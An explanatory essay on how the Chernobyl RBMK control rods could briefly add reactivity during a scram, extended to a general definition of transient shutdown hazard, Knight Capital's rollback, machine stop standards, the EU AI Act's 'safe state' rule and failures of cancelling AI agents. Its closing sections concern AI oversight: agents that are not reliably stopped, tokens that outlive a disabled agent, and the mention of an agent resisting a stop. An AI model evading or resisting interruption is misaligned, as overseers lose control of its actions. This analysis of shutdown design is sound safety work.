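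They also suggested that the sudden loss of four pumps may have started the accident. The records are evidence against this, because they show that those pumps slowed gradually and disconnected six seconds after the AZ-5 emergency shutdown began.

Borysenko and Goranchuk (2022), in *Model of reactivity accident of the RBMK-1000 reactor*, found that fuel could begin to break up at a reactivity below β, before the reactor became prompt critical. This makes it easier to see how the rods could have started the accident. They only had to damage enough fuel, or boil enough water, for steam to add the rest of the reactivity needed for a prompt runaway.

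The most recent reconstruction looks at the scale of the destruction. Bazulin and Fedosov (2026), in *The Role of Reactivity Effects in the Chernobyl Accident*, considered five sources of reactivity:

- the insertion of the rods
- steam in the fuel channels
- the loss of water from the control rods' own cooling circuit
- the heating of the graphite
- the destruction of xenon by the surge of neutrons

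They concluded that only the five together could explain an explosion that vaporised fuel and scattered graphite. The rods could still have been the trigger, because the first rise in power could have caused the other four.

The chain reaction stopped mainly because the fuel broke up, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The explosion lifted the 2,000-tonne shield above the reactor and made it impossible to insert the rods any further.

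### What would have happened without the button

The Soviet commission thought that from about 00:30, almost an hour before the operator pressed AZ-5, no emergency shutdown, automatic or manual, could have worked without damaging the core. It added that further studies would have to confirm this.

An automatic shutdown might therefore have ended the same way. At 00:43 the operators had switched off a signal that would have triggered an emergency shutdown when both turbines stopped. The IAEA's first review, in 1986, said this signal would have saved the reactor. By 1992 the IAEA's experts thought it might well have destroyed the reactor at 01:23:04, when the valves closed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, switching it off probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds.

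The two shutdowns would have differed, however. At 01:23:04 the pumps had not yet begun to slow, so there was slightly less steam in the core. Borysenko and Goranchuk found that the peak power depended significantly on the delay between the valves closing and the emergency shutdown starting. An earlier shutdown could have been less destructive, or could still have wrecked the reactor.

The reactor would still have been unsafe if the operators had not pressed the shutdown button. Soviet calculations showed that a large coolant leak in the same conditions could have caused an equally serious accident. The IAEA's experts thought that a pump failure or the rupture of a single fuel channel could also have caused one. Dyatlov disputed the fuel channel example, arguing that the escaping water would lower reactivity by cooling the graphite and adding a neutron absorber to the core. There is no sign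 that any of these failures was about to happen.

Different decisions earlier in the night might have mattered more. The commission thought the accident might not have happened if the staff had run the test at 700 megawatts, as planned, but nobody had yet done the calculations to check this. Dyatlov replied that the reactor had no safe power level. He had chosen 700 megawatts himself because he expected to test safety valves that needed a lot of steam, and the reactor's stability was not a factor.

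He also argued that the low ORM had made little difference. He estimated that the fall from the permitted 15 rods to 8 raised the reactivity that steam could add by 0.14 percentage points, when it was already 2.5 to 3 per cent. That estimate covers only the effect of steam. The low ORM also changed the effect of the scram itself. In Soviet calculations in the IAEA volume, a scram reduced reactivity at 15 rods but at first raised it at 7.

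There may have been a safer way to shut down the reactor. The operating rules allowed staff to finish a planned shutdown with the automatic power control system instead of AZ-5. That system moved 12 rods without displacers, so lowering them would not have had the same flaw. As power fell, the growing xenon would have helped keep it down. The commission had no model of its own to test such a shutdown. The operators had no reason to prefer this method, because nobody had told them that a low ORM could make the emergency shutdown dangerous.

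## Why the danger was missed, and what was changed afterwards

Soviet specialists measured the positive scram effect at Chernobyl's fourth unit in late 1983, during tests before it first operated. The reactor's designers then told every RBMK plant that they intended to limit the danger. By April 1986, neither the rods nor the operating rules had changed.

### Warnings from 1975 to 1984

On 30 November 1975, a fuel channel broke apart at Leningrad's first unit, the first RBMK, and the plant released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. The Soviet commission found this unconvincing, because the ministry that oversaw the reactor's design had responded by setting up a group to refine the safety requirements for all RBMKs. In May 1976 this group listed several unsolved problems, including how power would change after AZ-5 if the reactor lost its cooling water. The Kurchatov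 Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The group asked for new calculations to check whether the existing system was adequate, but the commission wrote in 1991 that the institutes had still not followed the group's recommendations.

Dyatlov gave a fuller list of what specialists recommended in 1976: a lower void coefficient, redesigned control rods and a fast shutdown system. The main worry at the time seems to have been whether the absorbers could enter the core before steam added too much reactivity. Neither account makes clear whether anyone had yet realised that the rods themselves could add reactivity.

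The designers tried to make the reactor more stable. In 1976 they decided to raise the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 1.8 to 2 per cent and to add automatic control of separate regions of the core. Even so, the void coefficient climbed to nearly +5β as the fuel burned up.

In February 1977 the design institute proposed that the emergency signal should also drive in the short rods from below. The Soviet commission described this as a way to offset the reactivity added by the other rods. That would mean the designers knew of the effect six years before anyone measured it, but the evidence is weak. IAEA experts dated the discovery to 1983, and short rods entering from below would have strengthened any shutdown, so the institute could have proposed them without knowing of the effect. Most RBMK units, including Chernobyl's fourth, never received the change.

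The clearest warning came in November and December 1983, when experiments during the startup of Chernobyl's fourth unit and the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania showed that, at both, rods entering from the top could add reactivity. The teams in charge proposed redesigning the rods to remove the lower column of water and limiting how far operators could withdraw them. Chernobyl's fourth unit went into service that December anyway, and without a test of whether a slowing turbine could power its pumps. Staff were still trying to establish this on the night of the accident.

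In a letter dated 23 December 1983, the Kurchatov Institute described how an operating reactor could reach a state in which an emergency shutdown might add reactivity. If operators switched off one of the two turbines and halved the power, xenon would reduce the ORM and distort the power profile until its peak was 1.9 times the average. The institute expected closer study to uncover more such states. It asked for redesigned rods and a new accident analysis based on the rods' measured behaviour. Until both were complete, it wanted a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw.

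The design institute responded to the problem in a letter of 2 February 1984. It considered several remedies, such as lengthening the linkage between absorber and displacer so that the displacer would hang lower, with less water beneath it. It adopted none and recommended only a limit on withdrawn rods. According to Dyatlov, a new rod design was ready by December 1984. That same month, a government council approved measures to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with safety standards, but the experts who drew them up had ignored some of the characteristics that later contributed to the accident.

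### The proposed limit on withdrawn rods

The design institute recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. This would have only modestly reduced the number of full-length water columns that a shutdown could push out of the bottom of the core. A rod lowered by half a metre still has 0.75 metres of water below its displacer, compared with 1.25 metres for a fully withdrawn rod.

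The Soviet commission calculated that a reactor could have obeyed this limit with an ORM of only 3 to 5 rods. A rough calculation for Chernobyl's fourth unit gives a similar result. In that unit, 187 rods entered from above, so with 150 fully withdrawn, 37 would still be at least partly inserted. If each of these had a tenth of its 5-metre absorber in the core, and its effect were proportional to depth, together they would count as about four rods. The ORM just before the accident was about 8, so the limit would have permitted a state at least as dangerous as the one on 26 April.

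Operators would still have had to keep the ORM at 15 or above under a separate rule. The new limit would have helped mainly by drawing their attention to fully withdrawn rods, which they could have counted from the position indicators without waiting for a computer. But the design institute never imposed it, and the IAEA's experts concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The commission thought the Kurchatov Institute's proposals might have prevented the accident, but those included both new rods and a temporary limit.

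### Why the organisations left the flaw in place

Nobody had analysed how the shutdown system would perform across the reactor's full operating range. According to the Soviet commission, the designers had sized the system to cope with water boiling in the fuel channels of a cold reactor, steam condensing as the fuel cooled, and some emergency rods getting stuck. They had not allowed for the wide variation in the void coefficient or for the reactivity that the rods could add, and they had not worked out how fast the emergency rods needed to be. All the rods moved at the same speed, and staff could reassign an emergency rod to ordinary control, so there was little practical difference between emergency and control rods.

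The danger was missed partly because computers were poor, and three-dimensional models that could represent such a core became available only shortly before the accident. But this does not explain why nobody acted after 1983, when specialists measured the effect directly.

Soviet regulations should have exposed these gaps much earlier. Designers had to list every departure from the nuclear safety rules and get each one authorised. The commission found that the RBMK broke nine articles of those rules, including one that required the emergency button to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably. The safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth units listed no departures, and three supervisory bodies approved it in 1975. Until 1984, one of those bodies, the committee that supervised nuclear safety, was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

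After the 1983 tests, the main obstacle seems to have been a belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The IAEA's experts thought this view was widespread, and noted that those conditions then appeared "in almost every detail" before the Chernobyl accident. The belief was unreasonable even at the time, because staff at Leningrad had run their reactor with an ORM well below 15 before the 1975 accident there, and the scenario in the Kurchatov Institute's letter began with something as ordinary as switching off a turbine. Representatives of the institute later attributed the overconfidence to the Soviet Union's military reactors, whose years without accidents had convinced people that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety.

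The commission was inconsistent about how much the designers understood. It wrote in one passage that they had realised the full extent of the danger, and in another that they had never calculated the consequences and did not see that these could be disastrous. The second account fits their behaviour better, because designers who expected a shutdown to destroy a reactor would hardly have accepted a limit that allowed an ORM of 3 to 5.

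Concern for the electricity supply also influenced the design. An RBMK plant could provide a large share of the power on its grid, so the designers rejected the usual principle that an emergency signal should make rods drop quickly and stop the reaction. They planned to insert all the rods only if the plant lost all its power. In other emergencies, the system would lower the reactor's power in a controlled way and keep the plant running. The designers also left operators to change the settings for protection against low water in the steam drums, because an automatic change could have shut the reactor down completely. The commission concluded that the designers had repeatedly put production first and left protection to the staff.

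The needs of the grid help explain why the shutdown was slow, but not why it could begin by adding reactivity, because a slow shutdown can still reduce reactivity from the start.

Organisations also shared information poorly. A 1966 decree had made one ministry responsible for designing the reactors and another for operating them. Nobody told the people in charge of operating RBMKs the real causes of the Leningrad accident, and the IAEA's experts found that Chernobyl's operators did not know what had happened at Leningrad. Secrecy was only part of the problem. The design institute told all the plants in 1984 about its planned limit on withdrawn rods, and one of the tests had taken place at Chernobyl. Some people at the plant must have had a chance to learn of the effect, but nobody turned the warning into an instruction for the control room.

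The plants also needed approval from the designers, the Kurchatov Institute and the regulator for any crucial decision, but the designers and the institute were not responsible for the results. The commission found that no organisation was responsible for the overall safety of an operating plant.

### What operators understood by the ORM

Operators knew the ORM as a limit that kept enough rods available to even out the power across a large core. The Soviet commission found that before the accident, staff at RBMK plants did not know that the emergency shutdown also depended on it. Their instructions gave them little reason to suspect this. The list of important quantities to control at every power level included reactivity but not the ORM, although a separate section set limits for it. The section on planned shutdowns did not require staff to monitor the ORM.

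Experience with other reactors would also have misled them. In most designs, a fully withdrawn rod starts absorbing neutrons as soon as it enters the core, so withdrawing many rods does not make a shutdown add reactivity. Operators of the WWER, the Soviet Union's other main type of power reactor, were allowed to withdraw all its manual control rods. The RBMK needed a minimum amount of reactivity to be held down by rods. Dyatlov argued that a safety limit on this amount would naturally be a maximum, since the more reactivity the rods hold down, the more a mistake could release.

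The written limits were also inconsistent. The operating rules required a shutdown when the operational reactivity margin (ORM) fell to 15 rods. A design document for Chernobyl's planned third stage allowed the ORM to stay below the normal minimum for three days with the chief engineer's permission, and forbade operation only below 10 rods. If 15 rods had been the point at which the emergency shutdown became unreliable, the chief engineer should not have been able to permit operation below it.

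Operators could hardly control the ORM from moment to moment because measuring it took so long. They had to either wait for the computer or read the depth of each partly inserted rod, correct for an uneven scale and add up the results. On the morning of 25 April, when the computer gave a value of 13.2, an operator noted in the log that the calculation had left out the 12 automatic rods. The rules did not cover what to do when the figure was unreliable. The commission still assumed that the staff had broken the limit deliberately. The staff's doubts about one reading cannot justify running the reactor for hours without establishing the true value, but they knowingly risked only poor control of the power distribution and had no reason to expect that the shutdown itself would fail.

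The IAEA's experts thought the operators should have known better for a more basic reason. A rod inserted from the very edge of the core absorbs few neutrons at first, so with nearly all the rods starting there, a shutdown would have been too slow even if the displacers had been harmless. The experts considered awareness of this "second nature" to responsible staff. The criticism is fair, but they applied it equally to the designers who wrote the operating instructions.

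### How the first international review missed the effect

Soviet specialists suspected the rods within days of the accident. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov, that the reactor's design, not the operators' actions, had caused the accident. He soon wrote to the country's leaders too. Dyatlov later claimed that Volkov was retired early on an invalidity pension for speaking out. At the end of May a group of experts from the Ministry of Power also listed the faulty rods among the causes.

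In June a government council met twice to discuss the accident. Aleksandrov chaired it, although his own institute had overseen the reactor. According to the Soviet commission, the council paid too little attention to the calculations that pointed to the design, and blamed the accident entirely on staff errors.

Soviet representatives took the council's version of the accident to an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They blamed an extremely improbable combination of rule violations and did not mention that the rods could add reactivity. Yet the Soviet repair programme, announced less than a month and a half after the accident, already included keeping the rods 1.2 metres inside the core, which removed nearly all of the 1.25-metre water column below each displacer.

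The IAEA's advisory group, INSAG, based its first report, INSAG-1, mainly on what it heard at this meeting. Its members found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to construct others. They could not check the alleged violations against the actual rules, and warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.

Western analysts found the missing effect by trying to reproduce the accident from the data released in Vienna. The two humps in the power profile lay towards the ends of the core, where the fuel had burned less, so steam would have added less reactivity than the analysts had first assumed. With that weaker steam effect, some of them could not match the published rise in power, so they looked for another source of reactivity, which the rods could supply. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect publicly at another Vienna conference in 1987.

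INSAG's second report, INSAG-7, appeared in 1992 and corrected many of the earlier claims:

| Subject | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it | No such rule existed, although there should have been one |
| The drop to 30 megawatts | The operators made an error | The cause is unknown |
| Switching off emergency cooling | The operators broke the rules | The chief engineer could allow it and had done so, and it did not affect the accident |
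| Running with a low ORM | The operators broke the rules | They did, but the greater danger was to the shutdown and the void coefficient |
| The emergency rods | They were too slow | They were too slow and could add reactivity |

The IAEA's experts now put more weight on the design and on the Soviet regulatory system. They called it "reprehensible" that people had known of the rod flaw for so long without removing it, and wrote that their first report, INSAG-1, would have been different if Soviet officials had disclosed it. They did not retract that report as a whole, and they still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was far from its planned condition. Psychological studies cited by the Soviet commission support the change of emphasis, since they found that Chernobyl's staff were no better or worse than those at other Soviet plants.

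Dyatlov thought the shift did not go far enough. He thought INSAG was still defending the designers when it wrote that the effect needed "a particular configuration" of rods, because a sound design would have no such dangerous configurations. He also objected that INSAG's advisers included Soviet officials who had ignored the earlier warnings. All three officials he named appear in INSAG-7's lists of members and experts, so his complaint about a conflict of interest has some basis. But INSAG-7 also reprinted the Soviet commission's report in full, and most of the evidence against the designers comes from that report.

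### The repairs

The repairs addressed both the rods and the void coefficient, and most of them resembled proposals from before the accident.

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| Water below the displacers of withdrawn rods | Rods moved 1.2 metres into the core, then new rods with longer absorbers and no lower water column |
| Slow insertion | Faster drives, which insert the rods fully in 12 seconds instead of 18 |
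| No fast shutdown system | 24 additional rods that enter in less than 2.5 seconds |
| Strongly positive void coefficient | 80 to 90 extra absorbers, a higher ORM, and fuel with 2.4 per cent uranium-235 instead of 2 |
| An ORM that was too low and hard to read | A normal range of 43 to 48 rods, a shutdown limit of 30, and a display in the control room |
| Unstable operation at low power | A minimum of 700 megawatts for steady running |
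| Protection that operators could easily switch off | A system that requires two keys |

The 24 fast rods avoid the original flaw. They move through gas in channels whose walls are cooled by a thin film of water, so they have no column of water to push out and little to slow them down. Engineers tested them at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988. According to a group of Soviet experts in the IAEA volume, they remove more than 2β of reactivity in less than 2.5 seconds. Before the accident, a scram at the permitted minimum of 15 rods removed less than 1β in six seconds.

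The other changes reduced the reactivity that a shutdown has to overcome. The extra absorbers and the higher ORM cut the void coefficient from about +5β to about +1β. Richer fuel made up for the neutrons the extra absorbers captured. INSAG warned that operators would lose the benefit of the richer fuel if they used it to keep each assembly in the reactor longer, because more heavily used fuel makes the void coefficient more positive.

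When the Soviet experts repeated their computer simulations of the accident with the modified reactor's characteristics, the reactor shut down quickly enough. Those simulations had disagreed widely about the size of the original surge, so they are better evidence that the repairs work than of how much safety margin the repairs leave. INSAG relied on officials' descriptions of the changes and had not inspected the reactors.

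Dyatlov objected to the higher operating reactivity margin (ORM). The extra absorbers take up channels that would otherwise hold fuel, so the designers could not fit enough of them, and he argued that they had raised the ORM only to make up for the shortfall. Operators are not allowed to use most of the larger margin. They have roughly 15 rods between the new normal range and the shutdown limit, about as many as before. As he pointed out, this still relies on the control rods to correct a fault in the core. But the new rods no longer have water beneath their displacers, so a low ORM should not make a shutdown add reactivity as it did in 1986.

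### The RBMKs still in operation

The Soviet Union built 11 RBMKs in Russia, four at Chernobyl and two of a larger version at Ignalina, which have since closed for safety reasons, according to Bellona's *From reactors to shipping*. Seven still run, all in Russia: two at Leningrad, two at Kursk and three at Smolensk. Leningrad's first two units shut down in 2018 and 2020, and World Nuclear News' *Core catcher installed at Leningrad's eighth unit* (2026) describes the newer reactors that will replace the two still running. Kursk's third unit returned to full power on 18 May 2026 after maintenance, according to www1.ru's *RBMK-1000 gets a new lease on life* (2026).

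The Russian regulator has let these reactors run well beyond their original 30-year design life. In January 2026, *Russia Extends Leningrad-4 Nuclear Plant Operating Licence For Five Years* (Kraev, 2026) reported an extension that could take Leningrad-4 to 50 years. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Smolensk's first unit is licensed until 2027 and its third until December 2034. The World Nuclear Association's *Russia* gives 2030 for both Leningrad units and Kursk's fourth, and expects the last RBMKs to close by the mid-2030s.

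## What it means for a shutdown to raise hazard briefly

An RBMK scram could add reactivity for several seconds before it ended the reaction. Stopping other machines or programs can also increase danger before reducing it. A general definition helps separate these cases from shutdowns that go wrong for other reasons.

### The definition

Suppose someone starts a shutdown at time 0. Let S(t) be the expected harm per unit of time at each later moment, and C(t) the expected harm per unit of time if nobody had started the shutdown. Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The extra harm due to the shutdown up to time T is

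E(T) = ∫₀ᵀ [S(t) − C(t)] dt

The shutdown has a transient hazard if E(T) is positive for some early T, although it would later turn negative.

C(t) describes what would have happened without the shutdown, which can differ from what was happening just before it. If a hazard is doubling every minute, it may keep rising for a while after a shutdown begins and still be lower than it would otherwise have been. So if power at Chernobyl was already rising when the operator pressed AZ-5, the scram would account for only part of the surge.

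The word "would" also matters, because it lets the definition include Chernobyl. The surge destroyed the reactor before the shutdown could bring any benefit, but the rods would have ended the chain reaction if the core had survived long enough for them to reach the bottom.

### A worked example

A faulty system might cause 1 unit of harm a minute for an hour if left running. Shutting it down could raise the harm to 10 units a minute for two minutes and then end it.

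| Minutes since the shutdown began | Total harm with the shutdown | Total harm without it | Excess, E(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 | +18 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 60 | −40 |

The system becomes less dangerous after two minutes, but the shutdown takes 20 minutes to make up for the harm it caused at the start. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the fault would have lasted longer than 20 minutes. If the fault would have cleared by itself after 15 minutes, the shutdown would cause a net 5 units of harm.

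Now suppose that any rate above 5 units a minute does permanent damage, much as RBMK fuel broke up once it held too much heat. Only the shutdown crosses this threshold. If the permanent damage adds 1,000 units, the total for the shutdown is 1,020 units, compared with 60 for leaving the fault alone. Without that damage, the shutdown results in 40 fewer units than the fault, so it becomes the worse choice once the chance of the damage exceeds 4 per cent.

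S(t) is an average over all outcomes, so strictly it should include this loss from the start. Calculating the loss separately shows how much can depend on one rare event that an estimate might leave out.

The threshold also changes which kind of shutdown is best. A slower shutdown might cause 4 units of harm a minute for eight minutes, or 32 in all. It would be worse than the fast shutdown if there were no threshold, but with the threshold it is the best of the three options because its harm never goes above 5 units a minute.

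Waiting is less attractive if the fault is growing. A hazard that starts at 1 unit a minute and doubles every ten minutes will cross the threshold by itself after about 23 minutes. Operators have some time to prepare a slower shutdown, but they cannot avoid shutting down.

### Inverse response in control theory

Control engineers have long studied inverse response, in which a system first moves the wrong way. A steam boiler is a common example. Adding cold water eventually raises the water level, but the level drops first because the cold water collapses some of the steam bubbles.

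Inverse response often comes from two opposing effects, with the weaker one acting faster. Engineers can describe such a system with a transfer function, which relates a system's output to its input. Here the input is a shutdown command that stays on, and the output is the change in hazard:

H(s) = 3/(s + 1) − 4/(s + 1)² = (3s − 1)/(s + 1)²

The variable s comes from a mathematical technique, the Laplace transform, that turns equations about change over time into algebra. The first term is a fast effect that would eventually add 3 units of hazard. The second is a slower effect that would eventually remove 4, so the final change is −1. At time t after the command, the change is

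h(t) = (1 + 4t)e^(−t) − 1

This h(t) is the same quantity as S(t) − C(t), so adding it up over time gives E(T).

| Time | Change in hazard, h | Excess harm so far, E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +0.89 (the peak) | +0.47 |
| 2.34 | 0 | +1.28 (the peak) |
| 4.80 | −0.83 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −5.00 |

As in the worked example, the hazard drops below its original level well before the shutdown has made up for the early harm.

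The top of the fraction, 3s − 1, is zero when s is 1/3. Engineers call a system with a zero at a positive value of s "non-minimum-phase". The position of that zero limits what any operator or controller can achieve, because it forces the response to satisfy

∫₀^∞ h(t) e^(−t/3) dt = 0

If the hazard ends up lower than it started, it must first have risen above its starting level, because the integral must be zero. This holds for any shutdown command that stays within finite limits and acts through the same mechanism.

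Under the same equation, a faster shutdown requires a larger early rise in hazard. Suppose operators want the hazard to fall by 1 unit and to stay within 10 per cent of that target from time T onwards. The early rise must then reach at least 0.9/(e^(T/3) − 1), which is 0.14 units for T = 6, 0.52 for T = 3 and 2.3 for T = 1.

Engineers can remove the early rise only by changing the equipment, as they did when they replaced the RBMK's rods.

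This model is linear, so it responds in the same way from any starting state. In an RBMK, however, whether a scram at first raised or lowered reactivity depended partly on the operating reactivity margin (ORM). The model can therefore describe a shutdown from one starting state but cannot show which states are dangerous.

### Problems that resemble transient hazard

A shutdown can disappoint or do harm in several other ways, and each affects E(T) differently.

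| Problem | Extra harm compared with not stopping | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The stop fails | None, but the original danger continues | An administrator disables an AI agent whose access tokens still work |
| The stop is a false trip | The whole cost of stopping, because there was no danger to remove | A broken sensor shuts down a healthy reactor |
| People lose a service they need | Grows for as long as the service is off | A grid runs short of electricity after a power plant stops |
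| Some of the hazard remains | None, if the same hazard existed before the stop | A reactor core stays hot after a scram |

These problems can occur together. If the shutdown in the worked example were a false trip, its 20 units of harm would bring no benefit. Frequent false trips also give operators a reason to switch off protection, which would make a real emergency worse. A failed stop can also make an emergency worse if people believe it worked and stop watching.

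A reactor core keeps giving off decay heat after the chain reaction ends. Just after a scram, this heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, or roughly 200 megawatts in a reactor as large as an RBMK. It falls below 1 per cent within a day. The scram adds none of this heat, because a reactor left running would produce the same heat and much more, so decay heat alone is not a transient hazard. But a reactor that has shut down no longer generates electricity for its own pumps. If outside power also fails, the core may be harder to cool than before, and the shutdown can then create a transient hazard. The turbine test at Chernobyl was part of an effort to solve this problem.

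### Safety measures that might make later failures worse

Some philosophers argue that safety work on AI could be harmful, for a reason that sounds similar but reverses the order of events. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her makes the fall worse. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

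1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the outcome worse.

In this argument, a safety measure works at first and does harm later, so E(T) starts negative and ends positive, the reverse of a transient hazard. The harm also has a different source, since the chalk is dangerous only because it leads to climbing further, whereas the RBMK's rods added reactivity directly.

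Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Others want to limit the damage when a failure comes. A third group, whom they call holists, object that the total harm matters, not the size of the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, that causing damage takes much less precision than providing near-perfect protection, and that safety would sometimes fail even if it were evenly matched with the danger.

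The holists' objection seems the most serious. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village, a town and a city, when the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the first target is now the town, but fewer people die overall. Cappelen and colleagues accept that judging by the first attack gives the wrong answer here. They reply that AI disasters are unlikely to be so certain or so independent of each other. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on how one failure affects the next, which its four premises do not describe.

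They also count the ability to interrupt an AI safely as a way to limit damage, and accept that ordinary measures of that kind can be valuable. Their concern would still apply if a reliable off switch encouraged people to build more powerful systems than they otherwise would.

### Knight Capital's rollback

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million, and one of the firm's attempts to fix the fault made the problem worse. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US regulator of share trading, describes the incident in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

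Knight's automated router broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock markets. In late July, staff installed new code on the router's servers so that customers could use a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested Power Peg, so the function kept sending orders even after the original order had been filled.

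In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight's eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

The router stayed connected to the markets while staff looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also contained Power Peg, so flagged orders now activated it there too. The SEC concluded that this "worsened the problem", but did not separately report how long the worsening lasted or how much it cost. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the rate of faulty trading could have risen as much as eightfold.

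This rollback increased the harm immediately, but it does not meet the definition of a transient hazard because it would not have reduced the harm later. It was a mistaken repair that left the router running, and if staff had done nothing more, all eight servers would have kept sending faulty orders.

Disconnecting the router from the markets would have been a real shutdown. Knight would still have owned billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares and owed billions more that it had sold without owning, but that hazard came from the faulty trading, not from any attempt to stop it. Delay was far more dangerous in this case than an abrupt stop, yet the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved and no clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

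The closest similarity to the RBMK is that the effect of an action depended on a condition that staff had overlooked. Rolling back to an earlier version is usually a cautious choice, because that version has worked before. Knight's old code had been harmless only because no order carried the flag that activated Power Peg. Once customers started using the new trading programme, their orders carried the flag, and restoring the old software did not change that.

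Knight also had a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

### Why cutting the power is not always the safest way to stop a machine

Engineers who design industrial machinery already treat the manner of stopping as a safety question. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop, which the motor manufacturer JVL reproduces in one of its manuals:

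| Category | How the machine stops | Power to its moving parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Without control | Off immediately |
| 1 | Under control | Off once the machine has stopped |
| 2 | Under control | Stays on |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on an assessment of the machine's risks. The standard allows category 1, which does not cut the power at once, because an immediate cut is not always safest.

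Robot arms show why both kinds of stop are useful. Universal Robots' *Glossary* says that in a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing away from its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it comes to rest. Near a person or an obstacle, a category 0 stop could cause a collision that a category 1 stop would avoid.

But a controlled stop needs a working controller, and a broken controller may be the reason for the emergency. Universal Robots therefore uses a category 0 stop when the safety-related parts of the control system have a fault, or when the robot exceeds a safety limit. Controlled movement is also not always safer. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian when it tried to pull over after a collision.

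Machines can also keep moving after the power goes off. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warn people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a halt. A coasting machine is usually no more dangerous than one running at full speed, so coasting is not in itself a transient hazard. It becomes one if shutting off the power leads people to enter that area before the machine has stopped.

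Under European Union machinery law, an emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and must set off protective movements where necessary. Manufacturers may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk. A power cut must not make a machine drop or throw whatever it is holding. The law also allows some circuits to stay live during maintenance to hold parts in place.

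The law also requires that the stop controls on linked machines can stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. A manufacturer must therefore consider how a stop affects the connected equipment as well as the machine that has the button.

### The "safe state" in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a less detailed rule for stopping AI systems. Article 14 covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and migration. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

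The Act does not define a safe state. A sensible definition would be a condition in which the stopped system, and whatever depends on it, can remain without causing harm. An AI system that has stopped computing may still not be in a safe state if people or machines are waiting for its next instruction.

Article 14 describes the state a system should end up in, but doesn't specify how much danger is acceptable on the way there. An RBMK was much safer with all its rods fully inserted than running at power, but some scrams could destroy the reactor before the rods were fully in. Regulators could interpret Article 14 more broadly, and the Act separately requires developers to manage foreseeable risks, which should include predictable dangers during shutdown. The machinery law addresses the problem more directly by requiring that the stop itself create no additional risks.

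Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it without changing its text. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

Many existing systems will remain exempt even then. The rules will cover a system already on the market only if its developer later significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that developers can also keep selling new units of an exempt type and model, as long as the design stays the same.

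For machinery, the European Commission must instead add requirements based on the AI Act's high-risk rules to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Makers of AI-controlled machines should then have to meet both standards, with a stop that ends in a safe state and adds no danger while the machine is stopping.

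## Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task

An engineer can inspect a stopped industrial robot in one place, but a software agent's unfinished work may be spread across several systems. By the time someone stops the agent, it may have reserved stock in one company's system, taken a payment through another's and sent a delivery request to a second agent. Stopping it prevents new instructions but leaves everything else as it was at that moment. Leaving the task unfinished can do harm even if the agent does not resist.

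### What a stop leaves behind

Cancelling an agent often fails to stop an in-flight action, one that has begun but not finished when the interrupt arrives. *Airlock* (2026), a study of ways to contain groups of agents, shows this in a comparison of common tools. It lists A2A, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to each other, as attempting cancellation without guaranteeing success. In Microsoft's AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a cancel command does not stop a synchronous tool, which the program waits for before doing anything else. CrewAI has no cancel command, only limits on time and steps.

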